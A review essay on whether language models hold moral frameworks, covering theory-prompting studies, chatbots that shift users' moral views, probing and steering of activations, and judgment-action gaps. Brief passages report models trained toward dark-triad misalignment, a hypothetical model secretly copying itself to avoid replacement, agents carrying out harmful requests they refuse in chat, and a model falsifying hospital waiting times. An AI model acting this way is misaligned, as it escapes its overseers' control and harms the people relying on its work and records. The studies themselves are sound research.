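Huang and colleagues tested how instructing a model to follow a single moral theory affects its answers. They gave six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, 100 scenarios with answers from existing datasets. The models matched those answers 60.8% of the time when they reasoned in four set steps and could draw on any theory, but 53.4% of the time when they had to reason from a single theory throughout.

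The supplied answers largely reflect ordinary moral opinion, and someone who faithfully follows one theory should sometimes disagree with it, so the drop doesn't show that the models apply theories badly. The 53.4% is also an average over five theories, not only deontology and utilitarianism. But the instruction did change some answers, so a model's answers when told to follow utilitarianism are a poor guide to its default answers.

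### How a deontological or utilitarian chatbot affects its users

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, from April 2026, describes two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to argue from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. The researchers report that each version reliably followed its principles in a validation study, whose details are in a supplement. The two versions also had opposite effects on users, which suggests that they argued differently.

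In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, exchanging two or three messages on average, and then judged it again. Two weeks later, they judged the same dilemmas alone again. The researchers used process dissociation to score each person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. The scores appear to be standardised, so that 0 is roughly the average over all participants and sessions, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

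| Version and score | Before | With the chatbot | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological version, deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological version, utilitarian score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian version, deontological score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian version, utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each version raised the matching score by more than 0.8 standard deviations and left the other roughly unchanged. Most of the increase remained two weeks later. The deontological effect declined by 0.23 and the utilitarian effect by 0.16, which is little reason to think that one lasts longer than the other. The researchers suggest that the deontological effect fades while the utilitarian one lasts, because only the deontological decline was statistically significant.

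The researchers also infer that participants had internalised the arguments. That is possible, but participants had discussed these same dilemmas with the chatbot, and some may have remembered what they decided. New dilemmas at the last session would have been a better test.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that did not talk to a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.63 higher on deontology and 0.60 lower on utilitarianism. People who used the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.61 higher on utilitarianism.

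Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation and the torture of terrorists. The researchers estimated an indirect effect for each policy by multiplying the chatbot's effect on the deontological score by the relationship between that score and support for the policy. By this estimate, the deontological version lowered people's willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian version had no detectable indirect effect on any of them.

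The evidence about policies is weaker than the evidence about dilemmas because the researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots but couldn't assign their deontological scores. People who reject harm in dilemmas may oppose some of these policies for other reasons, such as religion.

It would also be odd for one moral outlook to count against both abortion rights and the death penalty, and against both gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination. All 11 policies would be new, and the researchers attribute the result to a reluctance to endorse change, which they link to omission bias. Process dissociation can't distinguish that reluctance from deontology, so the chatbot may have made people warier of acting without making them more attached to duties. Asking some participants about repealing the same policies would help separate the two explanations.

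### Giving a model a moral outlook

Instructions can also affect a model's answers on subjects that the instructions don't mention. In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan and colleagues gave 12 models a moral outlook and then tested their politics. In the main version, the prompt described the model's outlook by giving its supposed answers to a moral questionnaire. These answers either all endorsed the outlook or all rejected it. For utilitarianism, the questionnaire had six dilemmas based on real events, such as whether to throw ten people out of an overcrowded lifeboat.

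The models then responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which places respondents on two scales from −10 to 10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. Models scored 2.35 points further right and 1.95 points more authoritarian when they endorsed utilitarianism than when they rejected it. Endorsing deontology moved them 1.49 points left and 0.68 points towards libertarianism on average, but the direction varied a lot between models.

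To check that the result didn't depend on one questionnaire, the researchers replaced the utilitarian dilemmas with six statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. The models again moved right and towards authoritarianism, this time by 1.05 points and 4.01 points respectively. The larger social shift may have little to do with utilitarianism as a theory. One of the six statements endorses temporary political oppression and another endorses torture, so having supposedly agreed with both could by itself lead a model to give authoritarian answers.

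The models followed some outlooks more recognisably than others. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how well the models' stated reasons reflected the outlook in the prompt. The average rating was 4.4 for an outlook based on care, 3.3 for utilitarianism and 2.1 for deontology. Yuan and colleagues point out that deontology has many rules and no single principle like maximising welfare. The choice of dilemmas may also have lowered deontology's score. Approving of paying a ransom to terrorists counted as endorsing deontology, and so did approving of releasing eight rape suspects because one was innocent. A reader might not guess what these answers have in common.

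Naming the theory didn't solve the problem. When the prompt said only that the model strongly endorsed or rejected deontology, the average social shift reversed direction. For utilitarianism, the average shift shrank but kept its direction, and the shifts were much less consistent across models. A model's behaviour "as a utilitarian" therefore depends on how the prompt conveys utilitarianism.

### Reading and changing a model's activations

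Prompts can show what a model does when it is given a moral theory, but not whether it already represents one. To look for such a representation, researchers examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. They might show a model thousands of acts that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable, record the activations *h* for each, and find weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

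probability of "acceptable" = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new acts, the activations contain information about acceptability, or about something that goes with it.

Steering changes a model's activations while it is running. In the simplest version, researchers choose a direction *v* and replace an activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. This tests whether the change affects what the model writes. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* finds a direction for each of several concerns, such as care and loyalty, and then intervenes on it to test its effect on moral judgments.

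Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, applied both methods to deontology and utilitarianism in three small chatbots: Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Yi 1.5 6B. Using ETHICS, a widely used set of moral questions from 2021, they trained probes on the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They looked for heads whose outputs predicted the answers to the deontology questions or the utilitarianism questions, and found many that predicted both.

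Next, they looked for units later in the same layers whose weights aligned with the first token of "deontology" or "utilitarianism" in the model's vocabulary. To steer a model towards utilitarianism, they blocked the signal from the shared heads to the units that aligned only with "deontology", and vice versa.

They tested the steering on 495 everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum used in several other studies. The model had to give a verdict on the narrator's behaviour, then a one-sentence reason beginning with "From a" and the name of one of the two theories. The table shows the average probability of "utilitarianism" in that position, as a percentage of the combined probability of the two names.

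| Model | No steering | Steered to utilitarianism | Steered to deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 62 | 84 | 20 |
| Vicuna 7B | 81 | 61 | 15 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 58 | 89 | 16 |

Five of the six changes are in the intended direction, and most are large. The exception is Vicuna, which named utilitarianism less often when steered towards it than when not steered. This change is in the wrong direction, though Yuan and colleagues describe it as a milder response.

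A finer method lets the user choose a percentage. The researchers found one direction for each theory, *u* and *d*, and made the smallest change to the activations that satisfies

*k*(*d* − *u*)·*h*′ = log(deontological share ÷ utilitarian share)

where *h*′ is the changed activation and *k* is a constant. For a target of 80% deontology, the right-hand side is log 4, or about 1.39. At every setting from 0% to 100%, Llama's average was within five points of the target.

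These percentages measure how often a model names each theory, not whether it approves of the narrator's behaviour. The model names the theory after giving its verdict, so the name may be a label for a decision it has already written down. The researchers also selected units by their connection to the theories' names, so it isn't surprising that blocking those units changed how often the names appeared.

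Two further checks make it less likely that steering changed only which theory the model named. Human annotators read 100 outputs from each model and judged that the reason matched the named theory in 81% of Llama's outputs and 85% of Vicuna's. The researchers also asked Llama, without naming either theory, whether never violating rights or duties should take priority over maximising overall welfare, or the reverse. As the target went from fully utilitarian to fully deontological, the share of answers choosing welfare fell from 100% to 0%.

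The second check is the better evidence, but it used only one question, and deontology was always labelled A. The result would have been the same if the steering had only made the model more likely to write "A". Swapping the two options would rule out that explanation.

### Whether the probes found a theory

Steering a model with a theory that probes seem to have found in its activations does not show that the model uses that theory when nobody intervenes. The first reason is that the probes may not have found a theory at all.

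Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) argue in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* that neither the deontology part nor the utilitarianism part of ETHICS measures adherence to the theory it is named after. The utilitarianism part asks which of two situations is more pleasant, and even a committed deontologist can tell that a day at the beach is more pleasant than a day at the dentist. The deontology part asks whether something is acceptable, and a utilitarian can tell that breaking a promise usually isn't. They add that some utilitarians also endorse moral rules, so asking whether an act breaks a rule can't distinguish the two theories.

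Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as philosophers, also relabelled 100 questions from each of these parts. They disagreed with the official answer to 19% of the pleasantness questions. In the deontology part, 18% of the questions required only knowledge of what is physically possible, not ethical reasoning.

A probe for "utilitarianism" trained on these questions may therefore detect pleasantness, and a probe for "deontology" may detect acceptability. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of ETHICS but reply that their steering also works on other datasets. This shows that the intervention is useful beyond ETHICS, but not that the heads they found represent moral theories, because the main outcome on the other datasets was still the theory's name.

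In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on each of the five parts of ETHICS in six models and tested each probe on the other parts. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on deontology classified 67% of the virtue questions correctly, but one trained on commonsense morality classified 51% of the justice questions correctly, which is close to chance. They conclude that models don't represent ethics as a single scale from bad to good.

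But the probes could transfer unevenly even if a model had only that one scale. In the utilitarianism part, the right answer is whether the more pleasant situation is A or B, and the researchers randomised the order. A probe that perfectly detected good acts could not predict the answer.

Xu and colleagues also found that three models gave more variable answers when the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36. They note that harder questions could cause both the disagreement and the variability. The disagreement also may not be a moral conflict, since one probe was trained to judge acceptability and the other to pick the more pleasant situation.

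After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran two further checks, and both cast doubt on their probes despite the probes' high accuracy. When they reworded the questions without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions often changed. When they steered the models along the probes' directions, the models' preference for answering A or B changed, but their accuracy on the ethical questions didn't improve. The probes had apparently picked up features of the wording and the task.

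### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a probe that did detect a moral theory wouldn't show that the theory affects the model's decisions. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict the mix of five theories in each step of a model's written reasoning. The probes' error was 17% to 22% lower than that of a guess based only on the step's number. But the probes read the model's activations at the end of each step, after the model had written it. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that the text mentioned duties, without finding anything that had led the model to mention them.

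The best layers for detecting the theories differed from the best layers for steering the models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe worked best at layer 63 of 81, but steering had its largest estimated effect at layer 6. In Qwen2.5 72B, the corresponding layers were 17 and 1. These estimates are rough because the researchers altered stored activations without having the models generate new text.

Successful steering is also limited evidence about a model's default tendencies. Adding a utilitarian direction is rather like adding a utilitarian instruction, because both show what the model does after someone has intervened.

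A better experiment would remove the difference between the tasks. Researchers could use the CNI dilemmas, which vary the norm and the consequences separately. Every prompt would ask the same question in the same format without naming either theory, and each dilemma would appear with its options in both orders. Researchers would train one probe to predict what the norm requires and another to predict which choice has the better outcome. Both probes would have to work on new scenarios and on paraphrases, and do better than a classifier given only the words of the prompt.

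The researchers would then remove the outcome direction from the activations instead of adding to it. If the model had been using the information in that direction, its verdicts should become less sensitive to the amount of good at stake but remain about as sensitive to the norm. Removing a random direction of the same size should not reduce either sensitivity. A positive result would show that the model weighs outcomes by default, though not that it is a utilitarian, since most deontologists weigh outcomes too.

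A negative result would be harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues could read the theories almost as well from 26 of Llama's 81 layers as from the best one, so a model may still have the information in one layer after researchers remove it from another.

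## Whether a model's answers show that it has a moral framework

A test can show that GPT-4o tells users to pull the lever, and a reader may conclude that GPT-4o is a utilitarian. That conclusion could mean any of four things:

- **Fit:** GPT-4o's answers match what utilitarianism implies in the cases tested.
- **Stability:** a lasting disposition produces those answers, so GPT-4o would give them again if someone reworded the question.
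- **Use:** GPT-4o represents what matters to a utilitarian, such as the number of deaths, and reaches its verdict by using it.
- **Commitment:** GPT-4o treats utilitarianism as a standard for its own verdicts and conduct. If a verdict turned out to conflict with the theory, it would revise the verdict.

A moral framework is a stable set of considerations that would explain a model's verdicts across many kinds of case. It therefore requires fit, stability and use, but not commitment. A program that printed "yes" to every question would fit utilitarianism in the switch case with perfect stability, but it would not represent anything about trolleys. GPT-4o-mini behaved somewhat like this program when it kept answering "yes" after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

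The inference from answers to a framework needs three premises:

1. The answers come from a stable disposition and not from the format of the test.
2. The disposition extends to new kinds of case as the theory would.
3. The theory's own reasons explain the answers better than refusal training, imitation or a preference for inaction.

If all three hold for the same model, it is reasonable to conclude that the model has the framework.

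### Whether a stable disposition produces the answers

Himmelreich treats the existence of a stable disposition as a hypothesis to test. Each version of a question is an attempt to measure the same tendency, and no version is the correct one, so agreement between versions is the evidence that the tendency exists. By this standard, GPT-4o has a stable disposition to reject pushing the stranger, while o3 has no stable verdict on pushing.

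Himmelreich also considers the view that models have no disposition and construct an answer from each prompt. His data can't rule this out, but the premise doesn't require much more than consistent answers. If a model constructs the same answer from every reasonable wording, we can predict its answer, whatever happens inside it.

The evidence of stability is better in everyday cases. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 3,000 situations from Reddit, with a choice of four actions in each. Each action expressed a different value, such as benevolence, security or power. How often a model chose each value varied by only about 2.5% across five wordings of the prompt. The models' value profiles were also almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between them.

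That stable pattern may not be a moral one. The average profile of 47 human participants also correlated at 0.99 with the models' profile, which suggests that some options were simply better advice than others. Someone can prefer the benevolent response to a family quarrel over the power-seeking one without holding any particular moral theory. The profiles also average over thousands of questions, so they could stay the same even if many individual answers changed.

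### Whether the disposition extends to lying

A utilitarian's reason for pulling the lever in a trolley problem applies equally to lying, breaking promises and spending public money. Evidence for the second premise therefore has to include cases other than trolley problems.

In *Incoherent by Design?* (August 2026), Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum tested three small open models on four such cases. In one, a woman dying with dementia wakes up terrified every morning and asks for her husband, who died five years ago. Her child says he is at the grocery store. The others concerned a library budget, a hospital's choice between two programmes and the dismissal of a remorseful employee.

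For each case, the researchers wrote three questions in the language of duty, three in the language of outcomes and three in the language of virtue, without naming a theory. They translated the replies into modal logic, a notation for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted, using Gemini and human annotators. Then they compared the three replies within each set:

contradiction rate = conflicting pairs ÷ pairs compared

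The study's headline figure, a contradiction rate of up to 78%, comes from duty-based questions about the lie to the mother, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted (three pairs for each of three models). Outcome-based questions about the same lie produced 1 conflicting pair out of 9, and virtue-based questions produced none. Over all four cases, the paper's entries for individual models give rates of 25% for duty, 19% for outcomes and 8% for virtue, but the paper reports 22% for outcomes and 14% for virtue.

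Even these rates probably overstate the inconsistency. In the main example, one question to Llama 3.1 8B described the lie as violating a universal duty to tell the truth. Another described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both replies described the matter as complex and said that the lie could be seen as compassionate. Nokhiz and colleagues found a conflict because one reply made the lie's rightness depend on motives and consequences and the other on weighing honesty against harm, but a person could easily believe both.

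In the library example, translating "morally correct" as "obligatory" created a conflict with a later reply, which said that a different budget might be justifiable. But two budgets can both be morally acceptable.

The study also doesn't test whether a model that gives utilitarian answers to trolley problems is also utilitarian about lying. To test this, researchers would have to vary how much good a lie does and check whether the model approves of the lie exactly when it does more good than harm. Approving of the lie to the dying mother isn't enough to show this, because many people who reject utilitarianism would approve of it too.

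### From one choice to a series

In *TPvG*, Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026) kept the moral question the same and changed the number of decisions. They adapted a laboratory experiment in which volunteers could keep some money or spend it to reduce electric shocks to another person. Eleven models played the volunteer in five text versions of the experiment. The table gives the average amount the models kept.

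| Version | Money kept |
|---|---|
| One choice, brief description | £0.36 |
| One choice, fuller description | £0.55 |
| Repeated choices | £7.28 |
| Repeated choices, more lifelike setting | £7.31 |
| Repeated choices, with the other person's reactions described | £4.86 |

GPT-4o kept nothing when it made a single choice, but kept £8.14 when it made a series of choices. Nine of the 11 models kept more in the basic repeated version than in the first one-choice version. The other two, the largest Qwen models, never kept anything.

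Neither theory readily explains the jump. A duty that forbids hurting someone for money still forbids it when the decision is split into steps. Splitting the decision also doesn't make the money more valuable or the shocks less painful.

However, the wording changed along with the number of decisions. The one-choice versions asked "What would you choose to do?", while the repeated versions asked how much the model would spend on this trial and gave more information about how spending affected the shocks. Asking for an amount may lead a model to pick a number in the middle. Qwen2.5-14B kept exactly £10 every time in the first two repeated versions, which looks more like a default answer than a new weighing of money against pain each time.

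Describing the other person's reactions significantly reduced how much money four models kept. People in the original experiment kept more as the consequences became more concrete, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to words about harm in the prompt. This comparison is shaky, because the paper's introduction describes the opposite result for people. A utilitarian might also spend more after learning how badly someone was suffering. The jump between one choice and several is therefore stronger evidence against a stable framework than the response to these descriptions.

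### Several theories behind the same two verdicts

Even a stable pattern of answers may fit several theories. Suppose a model always pulls the lever and never pushes the stranger. Act utilitarianism doesn't predict this, but at least four other views can:

- The doctrine of double effect permits some harms as side effects of a greater good but forbids intending them as a means, such as using the stranger's body to stop the trolley.
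- Threshold deontology holds that prohibitions give way when enough is at stake. Some versions allow a bystander to redirect an existing threat but require far more than five lives to justify using someone's body.
- Rule utilitarianism judges acts by the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. A rule allowing people to divert runaway trolleys might pass, while a rule allowing them to throw bystanders in front of trolleys might cause too much fear and abuse.
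- Common-sense morality gives weight to saving more lives and to not attacking people, and weighs the two case by case.

The two verdicts can't distinguish these views because each view predicts them about equally well. In general, answers favour theory A over theory B by the ratio

P(answers | A) ÷ P(answers | B)

and here the ratio is close to 1. Other cases can help. The table adds Thomson's loop case, where the one person's body stops the trolley, and a footbridge case with a million lives at stake.

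| View | Pull the lever | Push to save five | Divert in the loop case | Push to save a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | Yes | No | No, on the usual reading | No, in strict versions |
| Threshold deontology | Yes | No | Depends on the version | Yes |
| Rule utilitarianism | Yes | No | Depends on the rule | Probably |
| Common-sense morality | Yes | Often no | Usually yes | Probably |
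| Act utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In Madur's test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the sacrifice in the loop case. That answer fits the doctrine of double effect better than it fits most people's judgments. But double effect is also the standard textbook explanation of the trolley cases, so a model that only imitated textbooks would give the same answers. Refusal training could explain why a model won't push the stranger, since pushing is violent. A preference for inaction could also explain that, but not why the same model pulls the lever.

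Asking a model which theory it is using isn't enough to show that it has a moral framework. All five models that Madur tested labelled their verdict on the switch case "utilitarian". But Claude justified its verdict with the principle that minimising deaths is only "morally permissible", and added a proviso. A utilitarian would say that this is required, if nothing else is at stake, and would need no proviso.

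Training models on different values doesn't guarantee different verdicts. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, GPT-4o and two copies of it, one trained to maximise its payoff and the other to follow Kantian morality, all said every time that a self-driving car should swerve to save the larger number of people. The researchers acknowledge that these answers can't show whether the two copies had learned different preferences. The training may also have had no effect on crash dilemmas, since the original model gave the same answer.

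### Accepting a sacrifice without impartial concern

A model that pushes the stranger gives the act utilitarian's verdict in both standard cases, but that isn't good evidence of utilitarianism. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, points out that philosophers introduced these cases to solve a problem within deontology, on the assumption that utilitarianism was false. Common-sense morality also gives weight to the number of lives saved, but it doesn't require people to maximise welfare or to count everyone's welfare equally.

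Kahane also argues that rejecting one moral rule is not a step towards utilitarianism. Nearly everyone rejects some rules that others accept. Libertarians, for example, reject some rules about distributive justice, and socialists reject some about property. A utilitarian, by contrast, rejects every rule that would prevent the best outcome.

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested this in people. In their first study, 194 Americans judged the footbridge case and three similar dilemmas. Those who accepted more of the sacrifices tended to score higher on psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and to be more lenient about wrongdoing at work (0.25), such as an executive padding an expense account by $3,000 a year. Across the paper's studies, accepting sacrifices was not associated with impartial concern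 for others, even after the researchers controlled for antisocial traits. The correlations are modest, though, and don't suggest that most people who would push the stranger are psychopaths.

Models that researchers have deliberately made antisocial show a similar pattern. After training for narcissism, the models in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* accepted harmful acts more often. By the process dissociation formulas, their sensitivity to outcomes stayed at 0.27, while their sensitivity to the prohibition on harm fell from 0.69 to 0.45. Their answers to trolley-type dilemmas became more utilitarian without any sign of greater concern for total welfare.

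### Knowing the reasons and using them

The third premise also requires that a model use the theory's reasons. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) shows that models can at least identify many of the relevant reasons. Zhu and Lazar reanalysed *MoReBench*, in which philosophers wrote criteria for good reasoning about dilemmas and models scored poorly on some of those criteria. They thought this scoring was unfair because a good answer needn't mention everything on a philosopher's list.

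They therefore asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had. Lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Lists by four small models covered 81% to 86%, although those models' ordinary answers had met only 53% to 58% of the criteria.

Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the criteria that it judged too specific, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check the rewrites. This changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Part of the apparent weakness in models' reasoning therefore came from the wording of the test. But more general criteria are also easier to meet, and the scores of strong and weak models moved closer together. The rise doesn't show how well the models weigh one consideration against another.

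A model may know the reasons without using them the way a particular theory would. The models' lists included duties and rights as well as consequences, so they show familiarity with several theories but no preference among them. Zhu and Lazar say their results leave open whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. Probes have a similar problem, since they may detect information in a model that doesn't affect its verdict.

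Models' stated reasons sound more principled than people's. Kasat and colleagues placed 86% of model replies at Kohlberg's top two stages of moral reasoning, while about 20% of people reason at those stages. The models' average stage hardly changed between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. This consistency is weak evidence that the reasoning is hollow, because a thoughtful person might also appeal to abstract principles in every dilemma. But it does show that principled language alone doesn't reliably show which considerations decided a case.

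### Judging an act and doing it

If the considerations behind a model's moral judgments also guide its conduct, the model should usually do what it judges right. In Reblitz-Richardson's *Principled Under Pressure*, OLMo-3 took the option it had judged wrong in 19% of the scenarios that showed clear signs of temptation or conflict. The rate was 10% after the researcher removed the pressure, and 58% when the prompt ordered the model to do wrong.

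Reblitz-Richardson selected the scenarios behind the 19% figure by how the model had acted, so it is not a general rate of misconduct. The figure also partly reflects the set-up, because OLMo-3 reasoned before judging but had to act at once. Its judgments were also unstable, since a paraphrase changed which option it preferred in 30% of scenarios. When models had to both judge and act without reasoning first, pressure widened the gap between their judgments and actions across all 586 scenarios by only 1.8 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 2.8 in Meta's Llama 3.1. The gap did not detectably widen in three other models.

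Strakhov and a co-author (2025) found a larger difference in an earlier experiment, which Reblitz-Richardson describes. Nine models first chose what to do in each dilemma in theory, then acted in it as agents with software tools. They reversed 47.6% of 351 choices, more often towards less intervention than towards more. The models made each choice only once in each mode, so some reversals were probably random.

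Both experiments still used short, simplified scenarios. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that real agents face quite different situations. A questionnaire might tell a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would have to notice this news in a colleague's email about an upgrade, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Nobody would list its options or tell it that the choice was a moral one.

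Agents also take many small steps, see the results and keep notes, any of which can change what they do next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. In another experiment they cite, standard preference training corrected a misaligned model's chat answers but not its behaviour in agentic tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between knowing and doing widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents.

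Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and most of it concerns safety rather than conflicts between duty and welfare. The evidence is a good reason not to assume that a model which refuses to push the stranger in a chat would respect the same prohibition when acting as an agent, but it doesn't show that agents are more utilitarian.

A gap between judgment and conduct also doesn't prove that a model has no moral framework. Kahane, Everett and colleagues note that some people eat meat despite thinking it wrong, although behaviour is often good evidence of what someone believes. We can usually explain such lapses in people by temptation. A temptation is harder to identify when a language model falsifies a hospital's waiting times, because the job at risk belongs to a fictional administrator and not to the model.

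### People are inconsistent too

One reply is that these standards are too high, because people would fail them as well. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values people endorsed in a questionnaire correlated at only 0.41 with the values expressed in their choices, not much better than the models' 0.32. The people and the models both made these choices by answering hypothetical questions, so the study doesn't compare what they say with what they do. Even so, people's general statements seem to be a rough guide to their particular judgments.

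This reply counters the charge that models are unusually incoherent, but it doesn't support calling them utilitarians or deontologists, because Kahane argues that those labels mislead when applied to ordinary people. If a person would pull a lever to divert a trolley, refuses to push someone in front of it and approves of a kind lie, we normally conclude that they have ordinary moral views, and the same answers from a model don't justify a grander description.

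### Partial patterns can still predict

Another reply is that a pattern can be useful without amounting to a theory. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked 16 values, such as privacy, for two models, both by the priorities each model stated and by the actions it chose in dilemmas. The two rankings were essentially unrelated (correlations of −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, neither clearly different from zero with only 16 values). Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly but first in their choices.

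But the choices were fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings from different kinds of dilemma agreed at 0.76 for Claude and 0.69 for GPT-4o. The rankings from differently worded direct questions agreed less, at 0.55 for Claude and 0.63 for GPT-4o. Claude's earlier choices would be a better guide to its next choice than what it says about its values.

This reply is right about stability when the predictions are about cases close to those tested. GPT-4o's answers to three versions of the footbridge question are a good guide to its answer to the fourth. But no one could have predicted from those answers that it would give up all its money to spare a stranger from shocks when asked once, and keep £8.14 when asked repeatedly.
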